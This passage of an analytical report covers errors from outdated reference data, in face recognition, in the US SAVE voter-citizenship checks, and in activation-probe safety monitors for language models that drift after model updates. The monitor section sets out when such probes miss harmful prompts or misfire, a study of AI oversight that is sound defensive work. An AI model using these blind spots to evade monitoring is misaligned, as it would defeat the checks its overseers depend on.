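| Customers with at least one failure | About 1,300 | 14 |
| Failed checks where an immediate retry also fails | About 2 | 1,400 |

The errors are a minor nuisance in the first case, but in the second, 14 people cannot use their accounts. A trial with 200 randomly chosen volunteers would have about a 76% chance of including none of the 14, and would then show no failures.

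E-gates could have a low overall error rate even if the survey's worst figure were accurate. Face Equality International cites an estimate that 72 million people worldwide, or about 0.9% of the population, have a facial difference. If e-gates never worked for 12% of them, and they travelled as often as everyone else, this would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rejection rate.

The bank could find the 14 customers by counting failures per person instead of per check, if it looked before they stopped trying. One survey respondent had "given up trying" to use face recognition for banking. If each of the 14 stopped after five failed checks, the year's log would contain 70 failures instead of 1,400, and the average rejection rate would fall to 0.007% even though the same people were still locked out.

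## Field evidence from outdated government records

The surveys of people whose faces had changed had only dozens of respondents, too few to show how often an outdated reference causes trouble in ordinary use. Checks of government records cover far more people. Since 2025, US states have checked tens of millions of registered voters against federal citizenship data, and county officials have investigated many of those flagged as possible noncitizens.

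SAVE, the federal service for verifying immigration status and citizenship, matches records automatically. It takes a person's details, looks for their entry in other agencies' databases and returns the status it finds there. It is not a model trained on examples, so its errors must come from an entry that is old or wrong, or from a search that finds somebody else's entry or none at all.

### Why new citizens appear as noncitizens

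SAVE dates from 1987 and for most of its history served offices that pay out benefits. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that election offices rarely used it because each query cost money, covered one person and required an immigration number issued by DHS, which election offices seldom have. In 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of DHS that runs SAVE, dropped the fee, allowed bulk uploads and connected the service to Social Security records. According to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number are now enough for a search.

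The new search key, the Social Security number, is much easier to obtain, but it leads to a file that the Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps for pensions and insurance. DHS, which carries out naturalisations, records them under its own immigration numbers. Many immigrants receive a Social Security number when they are first allowed to work, often years before they naturalise, and it stays the same afterwards. Reader Supported News' *DHS’s Data Grab Is Getting Citizens Kicked Off Voter Rolls* notes that new citizens are not required to tell the SSA that they have naturalised. It adds that in March 2025 the agency suspended a programme that automatically mailed cards to newly naturalised people, who now have to visit an office. If fewer of them go, more SSA records will stay out of date.

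In February 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune published a joint investigation of the new SAVE, which included emails showing the order of the search:

1. SAVE looks up the voter's citizenship in the SSA's data.
2. If the entry lists a citizen, the check is over.
3. If it does not, DHS searches other databases for something more recent, but it often has difficulty finding and matching everything the government holds on one person.

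A USCIS official told Missouri that the agency still could not access some of the most accurate citizenship data, which is in DHS's own records, because a search there requires the voter's DHS number and the agency cannot always find it. DHS, which runs the check, may therefore return an outdated citizenship status even when its own records contain the correct one.

People seldom lose US citizenship, so an entry that correctly lists someone as a citizen will almost always stay correct, while one that correctly lists someone as a noncitizen may become outdated. CBPP makes a similar distinction when it says SSA data can help prove that someone is a citizen, although the SSA warns that the data "do not provide definitive information on U.S. citizenship".

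Voter registration makes the problem worse because some people register at their naturalisation ceremony, on the same day that their Social Security entry becomes out of date.

### Missouri and Texas

In November 2025, Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 voters whom SAVE had flagged as potential noncitizens. The second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of Lennon's staff, whose initials were on his registration form. When Missouri sent out revised lists in January 2026, Boone County's had 33 names and the man was no longer on it. St. Louis County's list shrank from 691 names to 133.

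The two lists differed because DHS had gained access to passport records, which are more up to date for some people born abroad. One voter who was no longer on the St. Louis list was born in Slovakia and had been a citizen since 2019, so her Social Security entry had probably been wrong for about six years. Passport data can only help people who have applied for a US passport, so the shorter lists may still contain citizens who never did.

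In October 2025, Texas announced that it had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens after uploading its entire roll of more than 18 million voters. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica then surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters. In the 97 counties that had checked some of the names and supplied data, more than 5% of the people flagged proved to be citizens.

| Place | Voters flagged | Found to be citizens | Share | How officials found out |
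|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% | New federal search with more data |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% | New federal search with more data |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% | County checks |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% | County checks and voters' replies |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% | State driver's licence records |

The figures for the two Missouri counties are the numbers of names that dropped off their lists.

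Texas often already had better reference data. The state's licensing agency requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driver's licence. Potter County found such proof in the agency's records for three of its nine flagged voters. The secretary of state's office had not checked those records or told counties to do so, and several county officials said they had not thought of it.

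### Why 5%, 22% and 81% can all be right

In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, the US think tank where Friedman and Orey work, published a fuller evaluation based on four jurisdictions with detailed data. According to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), 22% of the people flagged were US citizens.

That figure is a share of flags, not of voters, and the two are easy to confuse. Nissenbaum (2026) writes in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE "misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens". Taken literally, this would mean about 13 million of the 65 million voters checked nationwide, but SAVE has flagged fewer than 30,000 people in total.

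The studies' results differ partly because of who was checked. Missouri started with about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to doubt, and SAVE flagged more than 1,200 people in seven large counties alone. That is at least a fifth of the group, compared with about one in 6,600 voters in Texas. If Missouri doubted these voters because of signs of foreign birth or an old immigration status, the group would have included many naturalised citizens, whose entries are the kind that go out of date.

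The share of citizens among flagged voters also depends on when a state ran its search. Missouri got its first results before DHS had the passport data, and the later search showed how many flags the new data removed. A state that first searched after the passport data arrived would never have seen those errors, so its share would be lower.

The Texas figure is also low because counties counted a flagged voter as a citizen only if a licence record proved it or the voter sent in documents. The calculation treated everyone else as a noncitizen. In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved they were citizens, and another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. The status of the other 58 was unclear. The true share of citizens could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 58 were citizens, to 83%, if all of them were. Among the 26 clear cases it was 46%, but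 these may not be typical of the rest, since citizens have documents to send and noncitizens have good reason not to reply.

The statewide figure of "more than 5%" is therefore a minimum. It would be consistent with the Bipartisan Policy Center's 22% if about one in four flagged citizens had proof on file or replied in time, but nobody has measured that proportion. The 22% is probably the better guide to what an election office should expect, although the four jurisdictions were not a random sample. They were those with good data, and offices that keep detailed data may differ from others.

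Another set of federal numbers does not belong in this comparison. Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) report in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* that the administration claimed in the summer of 2026 to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states, a count that DHS later treated as preliminary. According to Rivas, in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*, Nevada officials said that all 185 voters DHS had identified there as noncitizens were citizens. That would be an error rate of 100%, but it is not clear that SAVE produced those names.

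### How a rare error can make up a large share of flags

It may seem odd that a system which wrongly flags very few citizens can be wrong about a fifth of the people it flags. The explanation is that registered noncitizens are also very rare. The share of flags that fall on citizens is

citizens wrongly flagged ÷ (citizens wrongly flagged + noncitizens correctly flagged).

Suppose a state has a million registered voters, and SAVE wrongly flags one citizen in 40,000 and detects 90% of the noncitizens on the roll. These numbers are invented. The table shows how the results change with the number of registered noncitizens.

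| Noncitizens on the roll | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 25 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 25 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 25 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 25 | 74% |

The records are equally good in every row. If 1% of the roll were noncitizens, nearly every flag would be correct. At one in 10,000, roughly the rate states have found, more than a fifth of the flags are wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and it applies to any search for something rare, including monitoring an AI model for a rare kind of misbehaviour.

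Repeating the search can increase the share of wrong flags. Suppose the state in the third row removes the 90 noncitizens it found and repeats the search a year later. If no other noncitizens have registered, only 10 are left to find. But the citizens' entries are still out of date, so the office will flag the same 25 citizens again unless it recorded whom it cleared. The share of wrong flags then rises from 22% to 74%, even though the data has not got worse.

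The wrong flags also fall mostly on a small group. If 50,000 of the million voters are naturalised citizens and all 25 errors occur among them, each naturalised citizen has a one in 2,000 chance of a wrong flag, while a citizen born in the United States has almost none. An average over all voters hides this difference, just as an average rejection rate can hide the few customers whom a face check never accepts.

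In a court filing quoted in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the federal government reported that the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635. If the Bipartisan Policy Center's 22% held everywhere, about 6,300 of those flagged would be citizens, or roughly one in 10,000 of the voters checked. That rate comes from four jurisdictions, a weak basis for a national estimate, but even if the true rate were several times higher, well over 99% of the voters checked would not have been wrongly flagged.

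### The case for SAVE, and what states did with the flags

Officials who defend SAVE do not deny that it flags citizens. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for it, told The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that SAVE cannot always find the latest status of people born abroad, but said that states decide how to use its results. The twelve state agreements that ProPublica reviewed support this. They require election officials to take further steps to verify anyone whom SAVE does not identify as a citizen, and to contact the voter if SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship. USCIS told PolitiFact that it also checks by hand for inconsistencies before it returns such results to a state.

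The tool has also found people who were not entitled to register. In Louisiana, the secretary of state's office identified 403 registered noncitizens, 83 of whom had voted at least once, according to The Daily Signal's *10 States Checked Their Voter Rolls With a DHS Database*. In Denton County, election workers had mistakenly registered the 14 people who had declared that they were not citizens. Searching the rolls is a good way to catch such mistakes, and it also helps the people registered, since a noncitizen who votes can face prosecution.

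SAVE also flags few voters. In seven states with about 35 million registered voters, officials reported that it had identified roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, or about 0.01%. Utah's audit in April 2026, which Friedman and Orey describe, found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones among more than two million voters. Earlier efforts with other data went much worse. In 2012, Florida listed about 180,000 potential noncitizens, but further checks cut the list to 2,600, then 198 and finally 85, as PolitiFact recounts. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expects the revived tool to have little effect on elections and perhaps to improve the voter rolls slightly.

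This is a reasonable defence of SAVE as a first check. Nissenbaum reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center also concluded that SAVE is valuable as an initial screen but performs poorly as the sole judge of citizenship. But the defence depends on somebody doing the second check, and in late 2025 officials often acted before that happened. Missouri told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results. When asked whether that was the wrong order, Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said it was a "good point". The Texas secretary of state's office passed its lists to the counties without reviewing them, saying it is not an investigative agency. Some Texas counties looked for proof of citizenship, others only sent letters, and Denton County removed everyone who did not send proof by the deadline.

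Under a rule like Denton's, a county treats a citizen who misses a letter the same way as a noncitizen who ignores one. If 22 of 100 flagged voters are citizens and a third of those 22 fail to reply in time, the county will remove about seven citizens, and its records will show no error. Broderick said that USCIS also refers flagged voters to DHS for possible criminal investigation.

How a state treats the voters whom SAVE cannot classify may matter even more. ProPublica reported that, up to late August 2025, SAVE had identified 96.3% of voters as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens, but for 3.1% it could not find the person or needed more information. At those rates, a state with a million voters would have 400 flagged as noncitizens and 31,000 unclassified. If it demanded documents from both groups rather than only the first, it would write to almost eighty times as many people, most of them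 presumably citizens with a misspelt name or an incomplete record.

### The legal position

In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded version of SAVE, finding that the way it combined and disclosed personal data violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. An appeals court panel voted 2–1 against suspending the ruling. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the Supreme Court suspended it by 6–3 on 25 September 2026. States can therefore use the expanded service again for now.

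The timing of the November elections played a large part in the Supreme Court's reasoning. Federal law bars states from "systematically" removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but allows inquiries into individuals. The majority objected that the judge's order had prevented the government from using SAVE even for individual inquiries. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with the court's two other liberal justices, wrote that the majority had not considered the possible harm, including the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

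Neither order settles how accurate SAVE is. The case is mainly about privacy and the government's powers, so a final ruling for either side could leave the out-of-date entries as they are.

### An accurate match to a false record

When SAVE flags a naturalised citizen, it has usually found the right person's record, but the record is out of date. The same thing can happen in a face search, with more serious consequences.

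In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began using software that compared the faces of people passing its cameras with photographs of people on Argentina's national list of outstanding arrest warrants. According to Argentine press reports, police stopped a man that year and held him for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, several hundred kilometres away. The suspect was a different man with almost the same name. Someone had entered the wrong identity number on the warrant, and the system used those numbers to obtain photographs, so the innocent man's picture was on the list.

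The face match was correct, since the man in front of the camera was the man in the photograph. The record had been wrong from the day somebody typed the number, and nothing about either man had changed since. A stale record is a different error, such as a warrant that a court has withdrawn but nobody has deleted. Either error leads to the same arrest, but deleting old warrants promptly would not have helped this man. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the number on the list with the court's own file.

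More accurate face recognition would have made things worse for him, because a lower false non-match rate makes the cameras more likely to recognise a wrongly listed person each time he passes. Raising the match threshold would not reliably protect him, because he scores as high as any correctly listed suspect.

The errors in voter checks and wanted lists can be set out in the same way.

| | The entry is true | The entry is out of date or wrong |
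|---|---|---|
| **The search finds the right person's entry** | A noncitizen whom a clerk registered by mistake | A naturalised citizen listed as a noncitizen; the man arrested in Buenos Aires |
| **The search finds somebody else's entry** | A citizen who shares a name with a noncitizen | Both errors at once |

Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official, gave ProPublica an example of the error in the lower left, in which a Jane Smith who is a citizen is confused with a Jane Smith who is not. Searches with only the last four digits of a Social Security number make such mix-ups more likely. A rough calculation suggests that they are still much rarer than out-of-date entries, provided that the name and date of birth also have to match. Suppose that one voter in ten shares both with somebody else in the SSA's files, which is surely too many. The chance that the last four digits also match is about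 one in 10,000, so about 650 of 65 million voters would match somebody else on all three, and most of those other people would be citizens too. Misspelt names and looser matching rules would raise the number, and USCIS has not published how often these mix-ups happen.

An official can tell the errors apart by first checking whether this is the person the entry describes, which an identity document with a full number will usually show. If it is, the official can then check whether the entry agrees with its original source, such as a naturalisation certificate or a court file. In Buenos Aires, the police could not have learned anything useful by comparing the man's face with the photograph.

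An accurate record can also support a false claim if officials misread what the list contains. In July 2026, DHS reported about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. But Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most were applicants whose registration was still pending. DHS may have been right about these applicants' citizenship, but they were not on the voter roll.

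SAVE's own answers can become outdated references. According to ProPublica, the service stores the result of each query as well as the voter data that officials upload. In late 2025, a Missouri official asked USCIS why a voter whom SAVE had identified as a noncitizen in October appeared as a citizen in a more recent search. USCIS replied that DHS had since added the passport data. Anyone who saved the October answer and relied on it later would have had the voter's citizenship wrong.

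## Experiments on monitors kept in place after the model is updated

When a company updates a language model, the reference data behind its monitor can go out of date for every input at once, whereas government records go out of date one person at a time. In 2026, several researchers measured how often this happens by building a monitor on one version of a model and testing it, unchanged, on another.

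### What a frozen probe keeps

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activations. To build a linear probe, an engineer runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits one coefficient per number so that the total comes out high for, say, harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The score of a new prompt is

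score = w · x + b,

where x is the prompt's list of activations, w is the list of coefficients, w · x is the sum of each activation times its coefficient, and b is a constant. Freezing the probe means keeping w, b and the alarm threshold while the model underneath changes.

After fine-tuning, the same prompt produces different activations. If the changes cancel out in the probe's score, w · x, the score stays the same, however large they are. If they add the same amount to every prompt's score, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but the threshold is in the wrong place. The direction that separates the two groups can also rotate by an angle θ, which brings their scores closer together. Tsatsos (2026) shows in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the frozen probe keeps a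 fraction cos θ of the separation available in the new model, which is 87% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees.

There is some reason to expect the signal a monitor uses to survive a model update. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* that the concepts represented in a model's activations stay relevant after fine-tuning, but their pattern of activity changes.

The experiments cover several kinds of update. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA does the same to a quantized model.

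### Twelve updates to two models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four monitors on two small open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal monitor used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

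The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA fine-tunes (on general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three merged into the model's weights, and one QLoRA fine-tune on safety. Duan tested each monitor at six layers, with five probes per layer, which gave 2,520 test cells. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

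| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. This makes sense, since fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour and quantization is not.

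The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The merged fine-tunes are the same as the unmerged ones, so all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four per model. Almost exactly the same cells failed in the merged and unmerged versions. Duan gives a range of roughly 40% to 47% for the LoRA figure, which is surely too narrow because Duan calculated it as if the cells were independent.

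Duan also concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging. But the only QLoRA fine-tune used safety data, while the LoRA figure is an average over three kinds of data, so the difference between 54% and 43% might come from the data rather than the quantized base. Comparing QLoRA with the safety LoRA alone would be a fairer test.

### Why the four monitors fared so differently

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in detections at a 1% false alarm rate | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
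|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

These figures include the quantized models, although quantization hardly affected any monitor. Only 16 of the 768 large drops occurred after quantization, so at least 344 of the privacy monitor's 360 drops followed fine-tuning, or about 82% of its 420 fine-tuning cells.

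Duan suggests that some of this damage arose because two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly retrained how the models handle personal information. That cannot be the main reason, because even if the privacy monitor failed in all 120 cells with those two updates, it must also have failed in at least 224 of the other 300.

AUC exaggerates the difference between the monitors. It cannot exceed 1, so near the top of the scale a small fall corresponds to a large loss of separation. If scores follow bell curves, a fall of 0.05 from 0.993 means that the two groups have moved closer by 1.2 standard deviations, while the same fall from 0.848 means a shift of only 0.27. In standard deviations, the median loss is about 0.46 for the privacy monitor and 0.29 for the refusal monitor, so the privacy monitor's loss is about 1.6 times as large, rather than seventeen times as large as it is in AUC. The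 privacy monitor still did worse, because it started with less separation and lost about 31% of it, compared with 8% for the refusal monitor.

The same compression can hide missed detections. Let d be the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. Then, for bell curves of equal width,

AUC = Φ(d / √2) and detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate = Φ(d − 2.33).

For the high-stakes monitor, the median AUC before the update is 0.983, which corresponds to d = 2.99. The median fall lowers AUC only slightly, to 0.969 (d = 2.63), but it lowers the predicted detection rate at 1% false alarms from 75% to 62%. This loss of 13 percentage points is close to the 11.7 that Duan measured. AUC changes less because it averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases, most of which are easy to tell apart, while the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the few benign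 prompts with the highest scores.

By this measure the privacy monitor is only third worst. The formula gives it a detection rate of about 19% at its original AUC, so it had few detections to lose.

### Retraining, realigning and predicting

To find out whether fine-tuning had destroyed the signal, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells and calculated

share recovered = (AUC of new probe − AUC of frozen probe) ÷ (AUC before update − AUC of frozen probe).

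The median was 98%. The updated models still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a direction that no longer matched the frozen probe's coefficients.

Retraining a monitor may recover only part of the performance it lost when the model changed. The 2026 paper *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at the final stage reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Some of the signal may have become weaker or harder for any linear probe to find.

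Retraining needs labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair without labels. An engineer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map, A, that turns each new list of activations into something close to the old one. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations:

score = w · (A x) + b.

Of the 216 cells in this test, 111 were stale enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of them. The standard for success was lenient, requiring only that a repair recover half of the lost AUC or reach 0.70. A privacy probe that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75 would meet the second condition without any repair. But recovery was nearly complete. The privacy monitor's AUC was 0.855 before the update, fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after the repair. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of prompts made results much worse, so the repair depended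 on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before testing any of them on the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and some geometric properties of the old activations. For a family of updates absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so a company adopting a new model could use a table of averages and predict failures almost as well.

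### Probes that carried over to new models

Tsatsos obtained much better results on models that seem to have changed more. Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models, which had 7 to 32 billion weights and had learned to predict text but had no chat training. Each probe was then applied unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

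On XSTest, the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 across the eight successors. On a second set of prompts, which was not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC.

Such a turn does so little damage for two reasons. First, the probe keeps most of the separation: 82% even at 35 degrees according to the formula, and 88% to 98% in the tests on distilled models. Second, the successors were easier to probe. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.908 for the original probe on the base model. The frozen probe scored 0.897 on the distilled model, which was 0.011 below its score on the base model and 0.033 below the new probe's score. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a similar improvement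 in another model family, OLMo-3, where probes for true statements made fewer errors after chat training at every amount of labelled data.

The false-alarm rate was less stable than the AUC. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

### Intact ranking, wrong threshold

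In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze it, and ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. The table shows five of the tests, all using the same collection of prompts.

| Update | False alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detections before | Detections after | AUC before | AUC after |
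|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 9.5 | 71% | 89% | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| OLMo-2 7B, first to second chat stage | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

With a second collection of prompts, the first Mistral update raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest increase in the study. If benign scores follow a bell curve, this means they rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. Scores for harmful prompts also rose, so the probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests, and every probe would have counted as sound under Duan's criteria.

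The last row is the most worrying for safety. The probe missed more than twice as many harmful prompts as before, but an operator would have seen only a drop in alarms and could easily have taken it for good news.

The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the second part, which mostly covered updates to chat models, it doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim warn against attributing this difference to the kind of update, because they also changed the prompts and the way they presented them to the models between the two parts. In the Llama row and the first OLMo-2 row above, for example, the prompt format changed along with the weights, so the format may account for part of the rise in false alarms.

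Shire and Kim reset the threshold by scoring 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and choosing the threshold that flagged 1% of them. This required no new labels, and in all nine tests in the first part it returned the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target. It also removed the extra detections. After the largest increase, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update and 79% after it with the old threshold.

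Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. It preserved AUC, but with one common method of fitting the map, the false alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that only rotates the activations, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. An engineer who uses Duan's repair would therefore still need to check the threshold.

Resetting a monitor's threshold does not help if its ranking of prompts has also deteriorated. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on a small number of examples, then used 100 benign prompts to reset the threshold of a frozen harm probe. Accuracy across models and layers ranged from 50% to 85% before the reset and from 60% to 85% after it, so the worst result was still not far above guessing.

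### Moving a probe between unrelated models

A chat model inherits most of its internal organisation from its base model, but two models trained separately have no such link. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models' activation vectors have the same length, but the probes did no better than chance.

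In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) converted probes trained on one model for use on another. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. They tested 30 pairings of six models from four families. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, the converted probes' margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) was 94% to 99.5% of the margin for a probe trained on the new model.

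The results were weaker for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUC was 0.78 for the simplest probes trained on the new model and 0.71 for converted ones. Part of the reason is that the same prompt can change one model's answer but not another's, so some of the old labels are wrong for the new model, and no rotation can correct them.

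Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps. These matched the neutral sentences more closely but transferred probes less well, because they shrank directions that the probes needed but that vary little in ordinary text. A good fit on the sentences used for alignment therefore doesn't show that a probe will transfer well, so the probe itself still needs to be tested. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model whenever the labelled examples are still available.

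Bakker and Louizos instead described each prompt by how far its activations lie from those of a fixed set of example prompts. Probes built on these distances also held up better than ordinary probes when the researchers quantized or fine-tuned Qwen models. But one that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, scoring about 0.52 to 0.53, compared with almost 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.

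### Why the results differ

The amount of training is a poor explanation for drops in monitor performance, since Duan found large drops after small fine-tunes and Tsatsos found almost none after large ones. Shire and Kim ran LoRA fine-tunes of 25, 100 and 400 steps and found that false alarm rates were disturbed most at 25. The content of the training mattered more than the amount. Safety data moved the false alarm rate five to seven times as far from its target as general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale.

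The disagreement is partly due to which property was monitored. Tsatsos's main test used XSTest, the same prompts as Duan's refusal monitor, whose median AUC fell by only 0.005. On that property the two studies nearly agree. But Shire and Kim cite average falls of 5 to 10 points for ordinary probes in Bakker and Louizos's fine-tuning experiments, which also used XSTest, so probes are not always stable on these prompts.

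Duan's figures also average over six fixed layers, including some that an engineer would not choose. Tsatsos picked the layer where the probe worked best before the update, as did Shire and Kim. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by as much as 0.106, and by 0.157 when they fitted the probes with a standard software setting that allows larger coefficients. Layer choice and probe fitting probably explain a good part of the gap.

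The results may also depend on whether the models had received chat training before the update. Chat training tends to make the signal clearer and can offset the damage to a frozen probe. Tsatsos's base models had not yet received it, while Duan's models had. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AUC also barely changed in Shire and Kim's updates from one chat model to the next.

Duan's study covered only two models and Tsatsos's four model families, so quirks of individual models could explain the rest of the difference between their results. Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes lowered AUC by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study, and they say they cannot explain the difference. Running Duan's probes on Tsatsos's models would separate the effect of the probes from that of the updates, but nobody has done so.

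All these models are small and open, with at most 32 billion weights, and they received ordinary updates that were not designed to evade a monitor. Most of the probes were applied to the prompt, before the model had answered. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's response, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. The results are therefore a weak guide to monitors that check a much larger model's own output for deception or other misbehaviour.

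### How far the comparison with ageing holds

Duan's updated models still separated harmful from harmless prompts after fine-tuning, even though the frozen probe failed. A new probe recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, much as a new passport photograph makes a traveller recognisable again after their face has changed.

A face changes a little every year, so an agency can estimate how long a photograph will last. A renewal interval in years would be meaningless for a probe, because a model stays the same until someone installs new weights. Whoever installs them knows the date and can test the probe that day.

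Ageing mainly causes false rejections, whereas a model update can raise or lower the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together. This is why one Mistral update multiplied false alarms and another halved detections.

Correcting a monitor after a model update is easier than correcting a face recognition system for ageing. People age at different rates, so a correction that suits one face may not suit another. In an updated model, every prompt passes through the same new weights, so a correction fitted on a few hundred prompts can work for the rest. An engineer can also run the old and new models on the same prompts, but nobody can take new photographs of a traveller's younger face. Realigning the monitor requires paired activations from both models, so a company cannot do it after deleting the old model without saving its activations.

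## Experiments on monitors when users and contexts change

A monitor can also become unreliable while the model stays the same, because what people send the model no longer resembles the examples engineers labelled. Prompts grow longer, software agents produce transcripts instead of chats, and slang changes. If a monitor does well in testing but badly in use, there are three possible explanations, each with its own test.

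| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The monitor never learned the property, only something that accompanied it in the training examples | Build cases in which the property and its usual companion come apart |
| The monitor learned the property, but the context moved | Take cases that the monitor gets right and change only what surrounds them |
| The property's meaning changed | Keep the texts the same and label them under both the old and the new definition |

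A low score on new data is compatible with all three.

### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Engineers often take harmful and harmless training prompts from separate collections, which differ in wording, length and format as well as in harmfulness. A linear probe uses whatever best separates the two groups. If all the harmful examples share a style, training doesn't penalise the probe for detecting that style.

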